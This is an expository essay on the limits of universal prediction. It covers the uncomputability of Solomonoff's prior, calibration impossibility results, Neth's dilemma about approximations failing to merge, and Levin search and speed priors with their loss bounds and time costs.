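Logicians rank uncomputable problems in the arithmetical hierarchy by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in a problem's definition. Lower semicomputable values, which an algorithm can approach from below, are at level $\Sigma_1$. Limit computable values, whose estimates eventually settle, are at the harder level $\Delta_2$. Two higher levels, $\Pi_2$ and $\Delta_3$, also matter here. To establish that a $\Pi_2$ value exceeds a given number, an algorithm would have to complete infinitely many confirmations, each of which takes a finite time. Estimates of a $\Delta_3$ value converge only if the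 algorithm can consult a device that solves the halting problem.

Leike and Hutter placed four versions of the prior in this hierarchy. Besides *M* and the normalised *M′*, they considered $\overline{M}$, which leaves out every program that eventually stops printing, and a rescaled $\overline{M}$ that assigns 1 to the empty string.

| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction of what follows |
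|---|---|---|
| *M* | lower semicomputable | limit computable |
| *M′* | limit computable | limit computable |
| $\overline{M}$ | $\Pi_2$, not limit computable | $\Delta_3$, not limit computable |
| $\overline{M}$, rescaled | $\Delta_3$, not limit computable | $\Delta_3$, not limit computable |

They also proved that none of the entries can be improved, although for the two versions of $\overline{M}$ they showed this only for specially built universal machines.

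$\overline{M}$ removes the programs responsible for the missing probability in *M*. On the four-program machine, *M*(0000) is 6/32, or 5/32 without the program that hangs. But removing these programs requires knowing which programs print forever, and a finite run can show only that a program has printed another bit, not that it will always print another one.

Leike and Hutter used this difficulty in a proof by adding a set of special programs to a universal machine. Suppose the *n*th special program prints a marker string and then runs ordinary program *n* on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, printing one more bit each time program *n* finishes. It prints forever only if program *n* finishes on every input. After a correction for the machine's other programs, the value of $\overline{M}$ for the marker string shows whether program *n* finishes on every input. If $\overline{M}$ were limit computable,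 a limit computable procedure could therefore decide which programs finish on every input, and no such procedure exists.

Leike and Hutter treat limit computability as the minimum for a useful ideal, because it is the highest level that an ordinary algorithm can approach. *M* meets this standard. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) applies the standard to AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions with a version of *M*. AIXI does not meet it, partly because no procedure can reliably detect when two actions are exactly equally good. A version that only has to choose nearly optimal actions can meet it.

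### Powerful computable predictors are complex

No computable predictor learns every computable sequence, and Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no simple computable predictor learns even all the simple sequences. His predictors guess 0 or 1, and a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses.

In the proof, the diagonal program prints a sequence on which a predictor *p* is always wrong, using only a copy of *p* and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. The Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence is therefore at most a constant above that of *p*. If *p* learns every sequence with complexity up to *n*, this sequence must have a complexity above *n*, so the complexity of *p* must be at least *n* minus a constant. A predictor that learns every sequence with a 1,000-bit program therefore needs about 1,000 bits itself,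 if the constant is small.

Legg also showed that roughly this many bits are enough. His predictor stores *h*, the number of programs of at most *n* bits that print forever. Before guessing the next bit, it runs all programs of at most *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have printed a bit at that position. This wait always ends because *h* programs print forever. The predictor then guesses the bit printed by the first of these programs that agrees with the data so far. Late enough in the sequence, only the programs that print forever get that far, and the data eventually rule out the wrong ones. Storing *h* takes about *n* bits, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of *n*. No algorithm can calculate *h* for every *n*, so someone has to supply it.

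A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated its beginning. But a simple computable predictor cannot learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. *M* has a short definition and learns them all, and Legg's theorem doesn't apply to it only because no program can compute it.

Legg's result has a Gödelian extension. A short program can search through all proofs in a formal system until it finds a proof that some predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*, then print that predictor. The program needs only about $\log_2 n$ bits to specify *n*, but the predictor must have a complexity of about *n*. For large *n*, a program that short cannot print a predictor that complex, so if the system is consistent, no such proof exists. Legg estimates that for reasonable formal systems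 and machines the limit is around *n* = 1,000. Predictors that learn every sequence up to a higher complexity exist, but no proof in the system can show that a particular predictor does so.

The practical importance of this is less clear. Legg also describes one short predictor that learns every sequence that some program can generate in at most $2^n$ steps for the *n*th bit, once *n* is large enough. Sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute. However, his short predictor is extremely slow, and the diagonal argument applies again if the predictor must work within a time limit like the source's.

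### Forecasters who are certain of their own accuracy

Statisticians found a related impossibility in a debate about weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid showed that a Bayesian forecaster's own prior gives probability 1 to her being calibrated. He doubted that any prior could guarantee calibration for every possible sequence of weather, but he did not rule it out.

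Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the question by describing, for any prior, a source whose chance of rain always differs from the forecast. When the forecast is 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher than forecast. When the forecast is above 50%, the chance of rain equals the forecast probability of a dry day. So it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast, and on 30% of the days with a 70% forecast.

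Dawid replied with a comment titled "The impossibility of inductive inference", concluding that there is "no universal algorithm" for induction. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, presents the result as a game that repeats Putnam's construction. An adversary makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so even a very weak form of calibration fails. Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many sequences, and Belot strengthened this by proving that failure is the typical case in a topological sense. The forecaster's prior, however, gives the set of all these failures a probability of zero. Belot sees the forecaster's certainty of success as a reason to worry about the link between Bayesian reasoning and rationality.

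None of these arguments depends on computability, because they require calibration on every sequence, which no forecaster, computable or not, can achieve. Putnam required success only on computable sequences, which *M* achieves but no algorithm does. Allowing uncomputable methods therefore solves Putnam's problem but not Oakes's.

Calibration is also an easier goal than learning. Someone who forecasts 50% at every step of 010101... is calibrated but has not learned the pattern. A forecaster who chooses her forecasts partly at random, and hides the draw from the adversary, can with high probability come as close to calibration as she likes. Randomness doesn't help with learning in the same way because, as Legg points out, the diagonal program can estimate how often a randomising predictor would guess each bit and print the less likely one.

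Stricter forms of calibration come closer to learning. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, Dawid (1985) proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet his criterion must eventually agree. He proposed treating the agreed values as the objective probabilities for that sequence of outcomes. Schervish was commenting on this proposal when he remarked that computability may restrict statisticians but not nature.

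### A price worth paying, or a proof that no method exists?

Solomonoff and Sterkenburg accept the same theorems but draw opposite conclusions. Solomonoff called a method complete if it could discover any regularity in the data. He held that a complete method must be incomputable, and he accepted this. Jaakko Hintikka had made a similar claim in 1965, writing that "any optimal inductive strategy must exhibit recursive undecidability". On this view, Putnam's proof explains why the ideal is incomputable and is no objection to it.

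Sterkenburg treats computability as part of what it means to be a method. If the Church-Turing thesis is right, a predictor that no algorithm can compute is not a procedure that anyone could follow, even with unlimited time and memory. He therefore concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

The failure of the Levin escape undermines the claim that *M* is the best of all possible methods, because *M* is best within a class defined by the probabilities of whole strings, while a method has to produce predictions. The failure does not affect the other defence of *M*, Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which concerns computable sources and assumes nothing about what counts as a method. However, the simpler mixture over all computable distributions has the same convergence guarantee.

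A defender could still call *M* the best compromise between Putnam's two demands, since it learns every computable pattern and is only slightly uncomputable. Sterkenburg answers that one could just as well call it unsatisfactory on both counts, because its predictions are not computable and it covers a wider class of hypotheses than detecting computable patterns requires.

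## Which guarantees survive when the ideal is approximated?

A forecaster who relies on estimates of *M*'s predictions has to announce a probability before the next bit arrives. She must therefore stop calculating and use the current estimate without knowing whether it has settled.

Sterkenburg argues that any rule for when to stop approximating *M* leaves the forecaster with a problem. If the rule is computable, so are her forecasts, and by Putnam's theorem they fail on some computable sequence. If the rule is not computable, she has no procedure to follow and still cannot use *M*.

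Allowing more computing time as the data come in doesn't help if the schedule is computable. Suppose a forecaster runs every program of up to *t* bits for $2^t$ steps before she predicts bit *t*. The program generating the sequence that defeats her has to repeat her whole calculation before it prints bit *t*, which takes more than $2^t$ steps. So it never prints the bit in time to influence her forecast, although *M* gives the program a positive weight.

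No computable stopping rule can keep the error below 0.4 on every string. On any computable sequence, the probability that *M* gives to the correct next bit approaches 1. But she never gives that bit a probability above 0.51 on the sequence that defeats her stopping rule, so from some point on, every forecast she makes differs from *M*'s by more than 0.48.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of *M* have a standard reply to each of two standard objections. When critics object that *M* depends on the choice of universal machine, defenders answer that the priors on different machines merge as data come in. When critics object that nobody can compute *M*, defenders answer that computable methods can approximate it. Neth argues that the two replies do not work together:

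1. The merging reply relies on absolute continuity. An event with probability zero under one Solomonoff prior has probability zero under all the others.
2. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
3. Another computable prior can give that same sequence a positive probability.
4. Absolute continuity can therefore fail between two approximations, and then the merging theorem no longer guarantees that people who use them will come to agree.
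5. A defender can keep *M*, which nobody can compute, or switch to approximations, whose forecasts may depend forever on which one she picked.

The second step follows from Putnam's construction. A prior's probability for an infinite sequence is the limit of its probabilities for longer and longer beginnings of that sequence. On the sequence that defeats the prior, each new bit multiplies the probability of the beginning by at most 0.51, so this probability is below $10^{-29}$ after 100 bits and zero in the limit.

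Neth illustrates the dilemma with the uniform measure, which treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, and a prior that gives probability 1 to endless 0s. However many 0s they see, someone who uses the uniform measure gives another 0 a probability of one half and someone who uses the other prior gives it a probability of 1, so their predictions never get closer.

Neither prior looks like a serious attempt to approximate *M*. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to *M* for some universal machine and some finite limits, because one can design the machine to imitate only that predictor within those limits. A defender could answer that nobody would choose such a machine.

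But the same problem can arise between two rich mixtures. Suppose Anna uses a computable mixture *A* of a great many hypotheses, which gives every finite string a positive probability, and let *z* be a computable sequence that defeats it. Ben uses the prior

$$B(x) = 0.999999\,A(x) + 0.000001\,z(x),$$

where *z(x)* is 1 if *z* begins with *x* and 0 otherwise. Before any data arrive, Anna's and Ben's probabilities for any event differ by at most one in a million. If the data ever depart from *z*, Ben drops the extra hypothesis and his forecasts become identical to Anna's. If the data follow *z*, then after 30 bits Ben gives the correct next bit a probability above 0.998, while Anna never gives it more than 0.51.

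### Agreement or polarisation

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, proved a general law that covers this case. Any prior *P* can be split, relative to another prior *Q*, into two parts:

$$P = \delta P^a + (1-\delta)P^s.$$

Here $P^a$ is absolutely continuous with respect to *Q*, and $P^s$ assigns probability 1 to some event that has probability 0 under *Q*. The weight $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the degree to which *P* is absolutely continuous with respect to *Q*. If both reasoners see the same data, and every finite string with positive probability under *P* also has positive probability under *Q*, then *P* assigns probability $\delta$ to merging and $1-\delta$ to polarisation. Polarisation means that the total variation distance between the two forecasts of the future approaches its maximum of 1.

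The proof treats *P* as a mixture of two parts, $P^a$ and $P^s$. If $P^a$ is selected, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives merging. If $P^s$ is selected, one reasoner gives some event probability 1 and the other gives it probability 0, and conditioning on shared data cannot change either probability.

For Ben's prior relative to Anna's, $\delta$ is 0.999999, so he gives polarisation a probability of one in a million. Anna's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's, so she assigns probability 1 to merging. They start with almost the same opinions about everything, but only Ben thinks they might end up disagreeing permanently.

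For approximations to *M*, the law implies that if one person's prior is not absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, she must give polarisation positive probability. Her prior also gives probability zero to the distance settling at an intermediate value, such as 0.6, or oscillating forever.

The law does not imply that polarisation is likely, or that it will ever happen. The person who holds *P* assigns the probability $1-\delta$, and someone with a different prior may assign a different one. This probability can also be tiny. Nielsen and Stewart note that absolute continuity can fail because one person gives a single event probability 0.000001 and the other gives it zero. It can still hold between people who give an event probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

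Two forecasters can also be polarised while giving nearly identical forecasts of the next bit, because total variation distance includes events that only an infinite amount of data could settle. Suppose one forecaster always gives a 1 a probability of one half, and another gives it a probability of $1/2 + 1/(4\sqrt{t})$ at step *t*. By the millionth bit, their forecasts differ by only 0.00025. But infinitely many bits would be enough to determine with certainty which of the two forecasters' probabilities generated them, so the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future stays at 1.

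Neth's pair of priors is an extreme case. The distance is 1 before any data arrive, so the disagreement cannot grow, and Nielsen and Stewart regard such cases as trivial. The law also applies in only one direction, because a single 1 in the data leaves the person who was certain of endless 0s with no defined forecast. The pair shows that approximations have no general guarantee of merging. It doesn't show that approximations people would choose tend to diverge, and Anna and Ben's case suggests that the risk may sometimes be very small.

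### Can anyone hold a prior that nobody can compute?

A defender might reply that her prior is *M*, not the approximation, and that she uses the program only to report it, much as someone can calculate with 3.14 without believing that π equals 3.14. Two such people would hold priors that merge, regardless of what their programs output.

Neth considers this objection and doubts that a physical agent can adopt an uncomputable prior. If an algorithm could in principle simulate everything a person does, all her forecasts and bets follow a computable rule. It is hard to see what would make *M* her prior rather than the prior corresponding to that rule.

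This answer assumes that nature is computable and that a person's behaviour settles what she believes. If nature isn't computable, an algorithm might be unable to simulate her. One could also deny the assumption about belief. Mathematicians can define an uncomputable number and prove things about it, so a person can surely think about *M* and try to match it, but the standard she tries to match is distinct from the degrees of belief she acts on.

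The comparison with π is also misleading. An algorithm can calculate π to any requested precision and bound the remaining error, but no computable stopping rule can do this for *M*'s predictions. The program may therefore give her incorrect values for her supposed prior indefinitely, without any sign that they are wrong.

Even if people can hold uncomputable priors, the reply doesn't restore the guarantee for the forecasts they announce. Suppose Anna and Ben both claim to hold Solomonoff priors and report them using *A* and *B* respectively. If the data follow *z*, their supposed priors both come to predict the sequence correctly, but their announced forecasts remain far apart, so anyone who relies on those forecasts still has to care which approximation produced them.

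### Agreeing on what to leave out

Another reply is to restrict the acceptable approximations to a group whose members are certain to merge. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* describes one principled way to do this. An infinite sequence is algorithmically random relative to a prior if it passes a specified class of algorithmic tests for patterns that the prior makes unlikely. For example, the proportion of 0s must approach one half in a sequence that is random relative to a fair coin, and one third in a sequence that is random relative to a coin that lands on 0 a third of the time, so no sequence is random relative to both.

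Suppose every sequence that is random relative to one computable prior is also random relative to a second. Then, with probability 1 under the first prior, the second prior's forecasts merge with the first's. This holds for several standard definitions of randomness, including Martin-Löf's, but not for the weakest one that Zaffora Blando considers. She interprets the condition as agreement about how uniform nature is in the long run. Two people can disagree about any finite stretch of data and still expect the same kinds of statistical regularity overall.

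Neth notes a drawback of restricting the approximations. If a community accepts only computable priors that are absolutely continuous with respect to one another, some computable sequence has probability zero under one member's prior, and therefore under every member's prior. On this sequence, every member's total log loss grows without limit, while *M*'s stays finite. No member can point out this shared failure by using her own prior.

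Someone also has to choose the community. Another group could adopt priors that all give this sequence a positive probability but give a different one probability zero. *M* gives every computable sequence a positive probability, so it gives no basis for excluding one rather than the other. Merging was supposed to make the choice of universal machine harmless, but a similar choice is needed before merging can occur.

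Part of the original reply still holds. If two people use mixtures of the same hypotheses and differ only in the positive weights they assign, their priors are mutually absolutely continuous, because either mixture gives an event probability zero only if every hypothesis on the shared list does. The choice of universal machine is therefore harmless in the long run if it changes only the weights, but it may have a permanent effect if it changes which hypotheses the approximation includes.

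Subjective Bayesians, who require only that a person's probabilities be coherent, face a similar problem. Zaffora Blando explains that they often cite merging theorems to show that personal priors don't make science arbitrary. Nielsen and Stewart answer that rationality does not require absolute continuity, so agreement depends on an extra assumption that Bayesians have not justified.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction do not appear to have answered the dilemma in print since Neth published it in *Philosophy of Science* in 2023. In November 2025, the philosophy archive PhilArchive listed only Neth's own works as citing the paper, though such lists are often incomplete. Sterkenburg discusses the dilemma in his 2026 chapter and accepts the observation behind it, which he attributes to the loss of universality. When a computable source generates the data, an approximation need not converge to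 the source's probabilities, so two approximations need not converge to each other.

### What a restricted mixture keeps

The regret bound does not require universality. A computable mixture's regret relative to the $i$-th predictor on its list is still at most $-\log_2 w_i$ bits, whether the list is finite or infinite.

The convergence and merging theorems still hold for every source on the list. Zaffora Blando gives the example of a mixture with weight 1/4 on a fair coin and 3/4 on a coin that lands on 0 a third of the time. If either coin generates the data, the mixture's forecasts merge with the correct ones. The mixture's regret is at most 2 bits relative to the fair coin and 0.42 bits relative to the biased one.

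A mixture over a restricted list of rules can still be useful, even if the list contains only finite-span rules like those Carnap was willing to consider. One such mixture gives weight 1/2 to Laplace's rule, 1/4 to the last-bit rule, which counts separately after a 0 and after a 1, 1/8 to the rule that looks at the last two bits, and so on. On the first 100 bits of 010101..., Laplace's rule alone loses 103 bits, while the last-bit rule loses about 12.3 bits if it gives the first bit a probability of one half. Because the last-bit rule has weight 1/4, the mixture loses at most 2 bits more than it does, or about 14.3 bits. An algorithm can compute all the mixture's predictions.

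Some approximations to *M* lose this bound. On the four-program machine, suppose the forecaster stops when only the third program has printed 0000. That program prints a 1 next, so she gives a fifth 0 a probability of zero, and her log loss is infinite if it occurs. By contrast, the regret of *M* relative to the program that prints 0s forever never exceeds 3 bits, because that program has weight 1/8.

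The proof of the bound works only if all the predictions come from the same prior. If the forecaster stops estimating *M* at a separate point for each prediction, programs that print their output late can change the estimates between one prediction and the next, and the fractions in the proof no longer cancel. She can avoid this by fixing a list of computable hypotheses and their weights in advance. But no algorithm can pick out all the programs that never hang, so her list must omit some of them.

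She can limit the damage from these omissions by giving half the total weight to the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin flips. This adds 1 bit to the regret bound for every other hypothesis, but it keeps her total loss over *n* bits to at most *n* + 1, even on a sequence that her mixture predicts badly.

Adding a rival's hypotheses to a mixture also often increases its loss very little. Ben's extra hypothesis makes his total loss exceed Anna's by less than two millionths of a bit on any sequence. On *z* he loses at most 20 bits in total, while she loses at least 0.97 bits at every step. If Anna and Ben had started with two quite different mixtures, they could both have switched to the average of the two, whose total loss is at most 1 bit more than that of the better one. For an equal mixture of 1,024 rival approximations, the total loss is at most 10 bits more than that of the best of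 them. The enlarged mixture is still computable, though, so it predicts some other computable sequence badly, and adding that sequence produces a new mixture that predicts yet another one badly.

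## What changes when running time is counted?

An algorithm can compute the forecasts of a restricted mixture, but it may take longer than the forecaster can wait. Levin's complexity measure, which counts running time as well as program length, is written *Kt*:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \big\{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)\,\big\},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program *p* takes to print *x*.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, *Kt* is computable. A program that contains the *n* bits of *x* and prints them shows that *Kt*(*x*) is at most slightly above *n*, so an algorithm only has to test programs up to that length, each for a limited number of steps. It can stop programs that hang, because a program that has run for too long can no longer give the minimum. But the number of steps these tests take grows roughly like $2^n$.

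### Sharing time among all programs

Levin used this measure to search for solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a large number. Someone who doesn't know which of two programs is faster can alternate between them and finish in at most twice the faster one's time. Levin search extends this to all programs by giving each program *p* a share $2^{-|p|}$ of the available time. It uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most 1.

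In phase *i*, the search runs every program *p* of up to *i* bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps and checks its output. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. If no program has printed a solution, the next phase doubles each program's number of steps. A program that needs *t* steps finishes once *i* reaches $|p| + \log_2 t$, so *Kt* is roughly the logarithm of the work needed to find an answer.

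If some program *p* solves every instance of a problem, Levin search takes at most a constant multiple of *p*'s running time, apart from checking time, even if *p* is unknown. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, therefore describes the method as the fastest for any search problem, within a constant factor.

That factor is about $2^{|p|+1}$, according to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017). For a 100-bit program, which is about as long as twelve characters of ordinary text, the factor is about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$. If the program solves a problem in a million steps, the search may need $2.5 \times 10^{36}$ steps, which would take a computer running $10^{18}$ steps per second about 80 billion years.

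The choice of universal machine also matters more when running time is counted. A longer interpreter only adds a constant to Kolmogorov complexity. But *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022) points out that each redundant bit a machine requires doubles the search time, so 30 redundant bits make the search about a billion times slower.

Hutter's method, described in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids the large factor. It searches through proofs for programs proven to solve the problem within a given time, and spends most of its effort on the one with the best proven time. The factor can then be arbitrarily close to 1, but the search for proofs adds a fixed delay that may be just as impractical. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, calls both methods "academic exercises". His own method reuses solutions to earlier problems.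 On a personal computer, it learned in about 0.3 days to print any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. Within a few more days, it built on that program to find a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

### Two priors that penalise slow programs

Levin search can stop when an answer passes the check. A forecaster has no such check before the next bit arrives, so she has to weigh all the programs that fit the data. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a prior for this purpose, the speed prior, which uses the phases of Levin search:

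$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The inner sum runs over the programs that have time to print *x* in phase *i*. A slow program first enters this sum in a late phase, where the factor $2^{-i}$ is small.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that $S(x)$ equals the sum of $2^{-2|p|}/t(p,x)$, up to a constant factor. They then proposed a variant that counts each program's length only once:

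$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Suppose only two programs fit the data. Program A is 10 bits long and takes $2^{20}$ steps, about a million, to print the data. Program B is 20 bits long and takes $2^6$ steps, or 64. A prints a 0 next and B prints a 1, and the extra time for that bit is negligible.

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
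| *M* | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-20}$ | 99.9% |
| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-26}$ | 5.9% |
| *S* | $2^{-39}$ | $2^{-45}$ | 98.5% |

*M* gives the short program, A, 1,024 times the weight of the fast program, B. Schmidhuber's prior also gives A more weight, by a factor of 64, but the variant gives B 16 times the weight of A. Under the variant, a program that is 10 bits shorter than another has the greater weight until it is $2^{10}$ times slower. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the limit is $2^{20}$, because each bit of length counts twice. A is slower than B by a factor of $2^{14}$, which lies between the two limits.

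The order of two programs can also change as more data come in, even if both keep fitting the data. Suppose one program prints *n* bits in $n^2$ steps and another, 30 bits longer, prints the same bits in *n* steps. The variant gives the first program more weight until *n* reaches about a billion, then gives the second more. *M* would always give the first program more weight.

### How well do they predict?

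If a program *p* prints the data *x*, its own term makes $S_{Kt}(x)$ at least $2^{-|p|}/t(p,x)$, so the total log loss is at most $|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)$. The limit for *M* is $|p|$, so the time penalty adds $\log_2 t(p,x)$ to the bound. With a 100-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps to print *n* bits, the variant's total loss is at most 140 bits over the first million bits of data and 160 over the first billion. For Schmidhuber's prior, the limits are 240 and 260. As with *M*, the same limits apply to the number of wrong guesses made by always picking the more likely bit.

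A sequence is computable in polynomial time if some program prints its first *n* bits in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Computer scientists usually formalize "efficient" as polynomial time. The logarithm of a power of *n* is a multiple of log *n*, so the number of errors under either prior grows at most logarithmically in *n* on any such sequence.

Filan and colleagues also proved a result about sources that involve chance. The source's distribution $\mu$ must be estimable in polynomial time, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can calculate every $\mu(x)$ to within a constant factor. If $L_\mu$ is the expected total loss of someone who knows $\mu$, and $L_S$ is that of someone who uses the variant, then

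$$L_S - L_\mu \le 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_\mu D_n}, \qquad D_n = O(\log n).$$

Hutter's bound for *M* has almost the same form, with a constant in place of $D_n$. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the excess loss grows no faster than $\sqrt{n \log n}$, so the average excess loss per step still goes to zero.

The proof describes a machine that turns random input bits into data from the source. It reads these bits as a binary number between 0 and 1. It divides this range into one interval per possible string, each as wide as that string's estimated probability, and prints the string whose interval contains the number. Every string *x* then has an input at most 2 bits longer than minus the logarithm of its estimated probability, and the machine processes that input in polynomial time. The variant therefore gives *x* at least $\mu(x)$ divided by a polynomial in *n*. The logarithm of that polynomial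 is the term $D_n$.

This proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior because of the double penalty on length. A thousand tosses of a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time typically need about 918 input bits. The double penalty applies to those bits, so it grows with the number of tosses, *n*. The resulting bound on the loss grows in proportion to *n*, which is no better than the bound for guessing. When a fixed program prints the data, the double penalty applies only to that program and adds a constant. Filan and colleagues suspect that the guarantee for random sources is false for Schmidhuber's prior, but did not prove it.

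### What the predictions cost

Both priors are computable because the error remaining after a given number of phases can be bounded. For Schmidhuber's prior, the phases after phase *k* add at most $2^{-k}$ in total. A program that copies out *x* contributes about $2^{-2n}$, so slightly more than 2*n* phases are enough for a good approximation. Running them takes a number of steps exponential in *n*.

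The variant takes much longer to approximate, at least by the known method. There are so many long programs that those with more than *k* bits could together contribute up to $1/(k+1)$. To make this remainder small compared with $S_{Kt}(x)$, which may be as low as about $2^{-n}$, the algorithm may need more than $2^n$ phases, each about twice as long as the last, so the time is doubly exponential. For a 20-bit string, $2^{2n}$ is about a trillion, while $2^{2^n}$ has more than 300,000 digits.

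| Prior | Any string of *n* bits | Along a polynomial-time sequence |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | exponential time is enough; polynomial time is not | polynomial time |
| $S_{Kt}$ | doubly exponential time is enough; polynomial time is not | exponential time |

The running times in the last column are lower because a fast program for the data contributes a large term early, so the algorithm can stop sooner. The algorithm must also estimate the probability of the wrong next bit, but that probability isn't too small either, because another program can run the fast one for *n* bits and then print the wrong bit. The time for Schmidhuber's prior still contains a factor of about $2^{2|p|}$. With a 100-bit program this is more than $10^{60}$, so the predictions are still impractical even though they take polynomial time.

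Filan and colleagues proved the lower bounds in the table with an adversarial sequence, much like the one Putnam used. For the variant, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could approximate $S_{Kt}$ to within a fixed percentage.
2. A program can use it to print, at each step, the bit to which the approximation gives the lower probability.
3. Printing *n* bits takes about 2*n* runs of the algorithm, so the sequence is computable in polynomial time.
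4. The guarantee for $S_{Kt}$ also covers the approximation, because a fixed percentage error adds only a constant to the loss. A forecaster who uses the approximation should therefore make only logarithmically many errors.
5. But if she guesses the more likely bit, she is wrong every time. No such algorithm can exist.

A similar argument works for Schmidhuber's prior. Neither prior is computable in polynomial time, because each can learn every sequence that can be computed in polynomial time. Likewise, *M* is uncomputable because it can learn every computable sequence. In general, a predictor that succeeds on every sequence in a class must lie outside the class if a program that runs a predictor from the class at every step still produces a sequence in the class.

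### Fixing the limits in advance

Repeating a polynomial-time calculation *n* times still takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time predictor's adversarial sequence can also be computed in polynomial time. Under a fixed time limit, computing the adversarial sequence can take longer than the limit allows. If a predictor takes $n^2$ steps to predict bit *n*, printing the first *n* bits of its adversarial sequence takes on the order of $n^3$ steps. A predictor for all sources with a fixed limit can therefore be efficient, although it needs more time than the sources do.

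Vovk (1989), in *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences*, used such limits. As Filan and colleagues describe his theorem, a source must run in polynomial time and may use only logarithmically many bits of its program for a string of length *n*. For each specific choice of these two limits, there is a polynomial-time predictor that succeeds on every source within them.

Simple counting suggests why this is feasible. If the first limit is $2\log_2 n$ bits, there are only $n^2$ program beginnings. Running each for $n^3$ steps takes $n^5$ steps, or $10^{15}$ when *n* is 1,000. But at that point the first limit excludes any source that needs more than 19 bits, and the step limit excludes any source that takes $n^4$ steps, however much data arrive. Filan and colleagues consider their variant more general because nobody has to choose a polynomial beforehand, but that generality makes its predictions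 take more than polynomial time.

Betting strategies show the same pattern. A martingale is a strategy for betting on successive bits from a fixed starting capital, and it succeeds on a sequence if its capital grows without limit. According to *Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* (2026), no polynomial-time martingale succeeds on every sequence where some other polynomial-time martingale does. But for every suitable time limit $t(n)$, a martingale that runs in about $t(n) \cdot n \log n$ steps succeeds on every sequence where some martingale within the limit does. With somewhat more than polynomial time, though far less than exponential, one martingale can succeed on every sequence where some polynomial-time martingale does.

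This kind of universality therefore does not require exponential time. But the method may need a very large amount of data before it uses a good strategy. When betting on strings of length *n*, it considers only the first log *n* machines on a list. If the list is ordered by program length, a machine with a 20-bit program comes after the millionth place, and the method ignores it until the data contain about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ bits.

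### What is still unknown

Besides the question about random sources, Filan and colleagues left open whether the loss bounds could be improved and how much of the gap between polynomial and exponential or doubly exponential time could be closed. They also suggested mixing probability distributions directly, with a penalty for each one's running time, but did not know how much computation this would take. No later paper appears to have settled these questions. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) later applied a truncated speed prior with fixed-length programs, and states that convergence to the full prior is not guaranteed.

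There has been more progress on *Kt* itself. The basic problem is to decide whether $Kt(x)$ is at most some given number. Brandt (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that no deterministic algorithm can do this in linear time, meaning a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. Hu, Lu and Oliveira (2026), in *Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds*, call it a well-known open problem whether polynomial time is enough.

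This question is open even though the corresponding question about $S_{Kt}$ is settled and $2^{-Kt(x)}$ is the largest term in the sum that defines $S_{Kt}(x)$. The adversarial proof works for the prior $S_{Kt}$ because the probabilities of a string's two one-bit continuations sum to at most the probability of the string. Choosing the less likely bit therefore at least halves the probability at every step, which is far too fast for a sequence that a fast program prints. But both continuations of a string can have almost the same *Kt* as the string itself, so choosing the one with the higher *Kt* need not lead to a contradiction.

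### A claim about the world or a limit on the forecaster?

Schmidhuber presents the speed prior as a claim that data come from a deterministic computation on a machine with limited resources. He postulates that all the strings no program can compute within *t* steps have a total probability at most inversely proportional to *t*. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* supports this with a thought experiment about a "Great Programmer" who simulates every possible universe by the fastest method. An observer inside one of the simulations should expect their universe to be quick to compute.

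Schmidhuber uses this reading of the prior to predict that the universe has a chance of at most $2^{-n}$ of lasting $2^n$ times longer than it already has, that radioactive decay only looks random, and that large quantum computers will not work well. A program needs at least *n* steps to print *n* bits, so the variant gives all strings of *n* bits together a probability of at most 1/*n*. The prediction about the universe's lifetime comes from this bound, which, taken literally, means that the data will almost certainly end at some point. The missing guarantee for random sources is less of a problem for Schmidhuber because, as a determinist, he thinks that no such sources exist.

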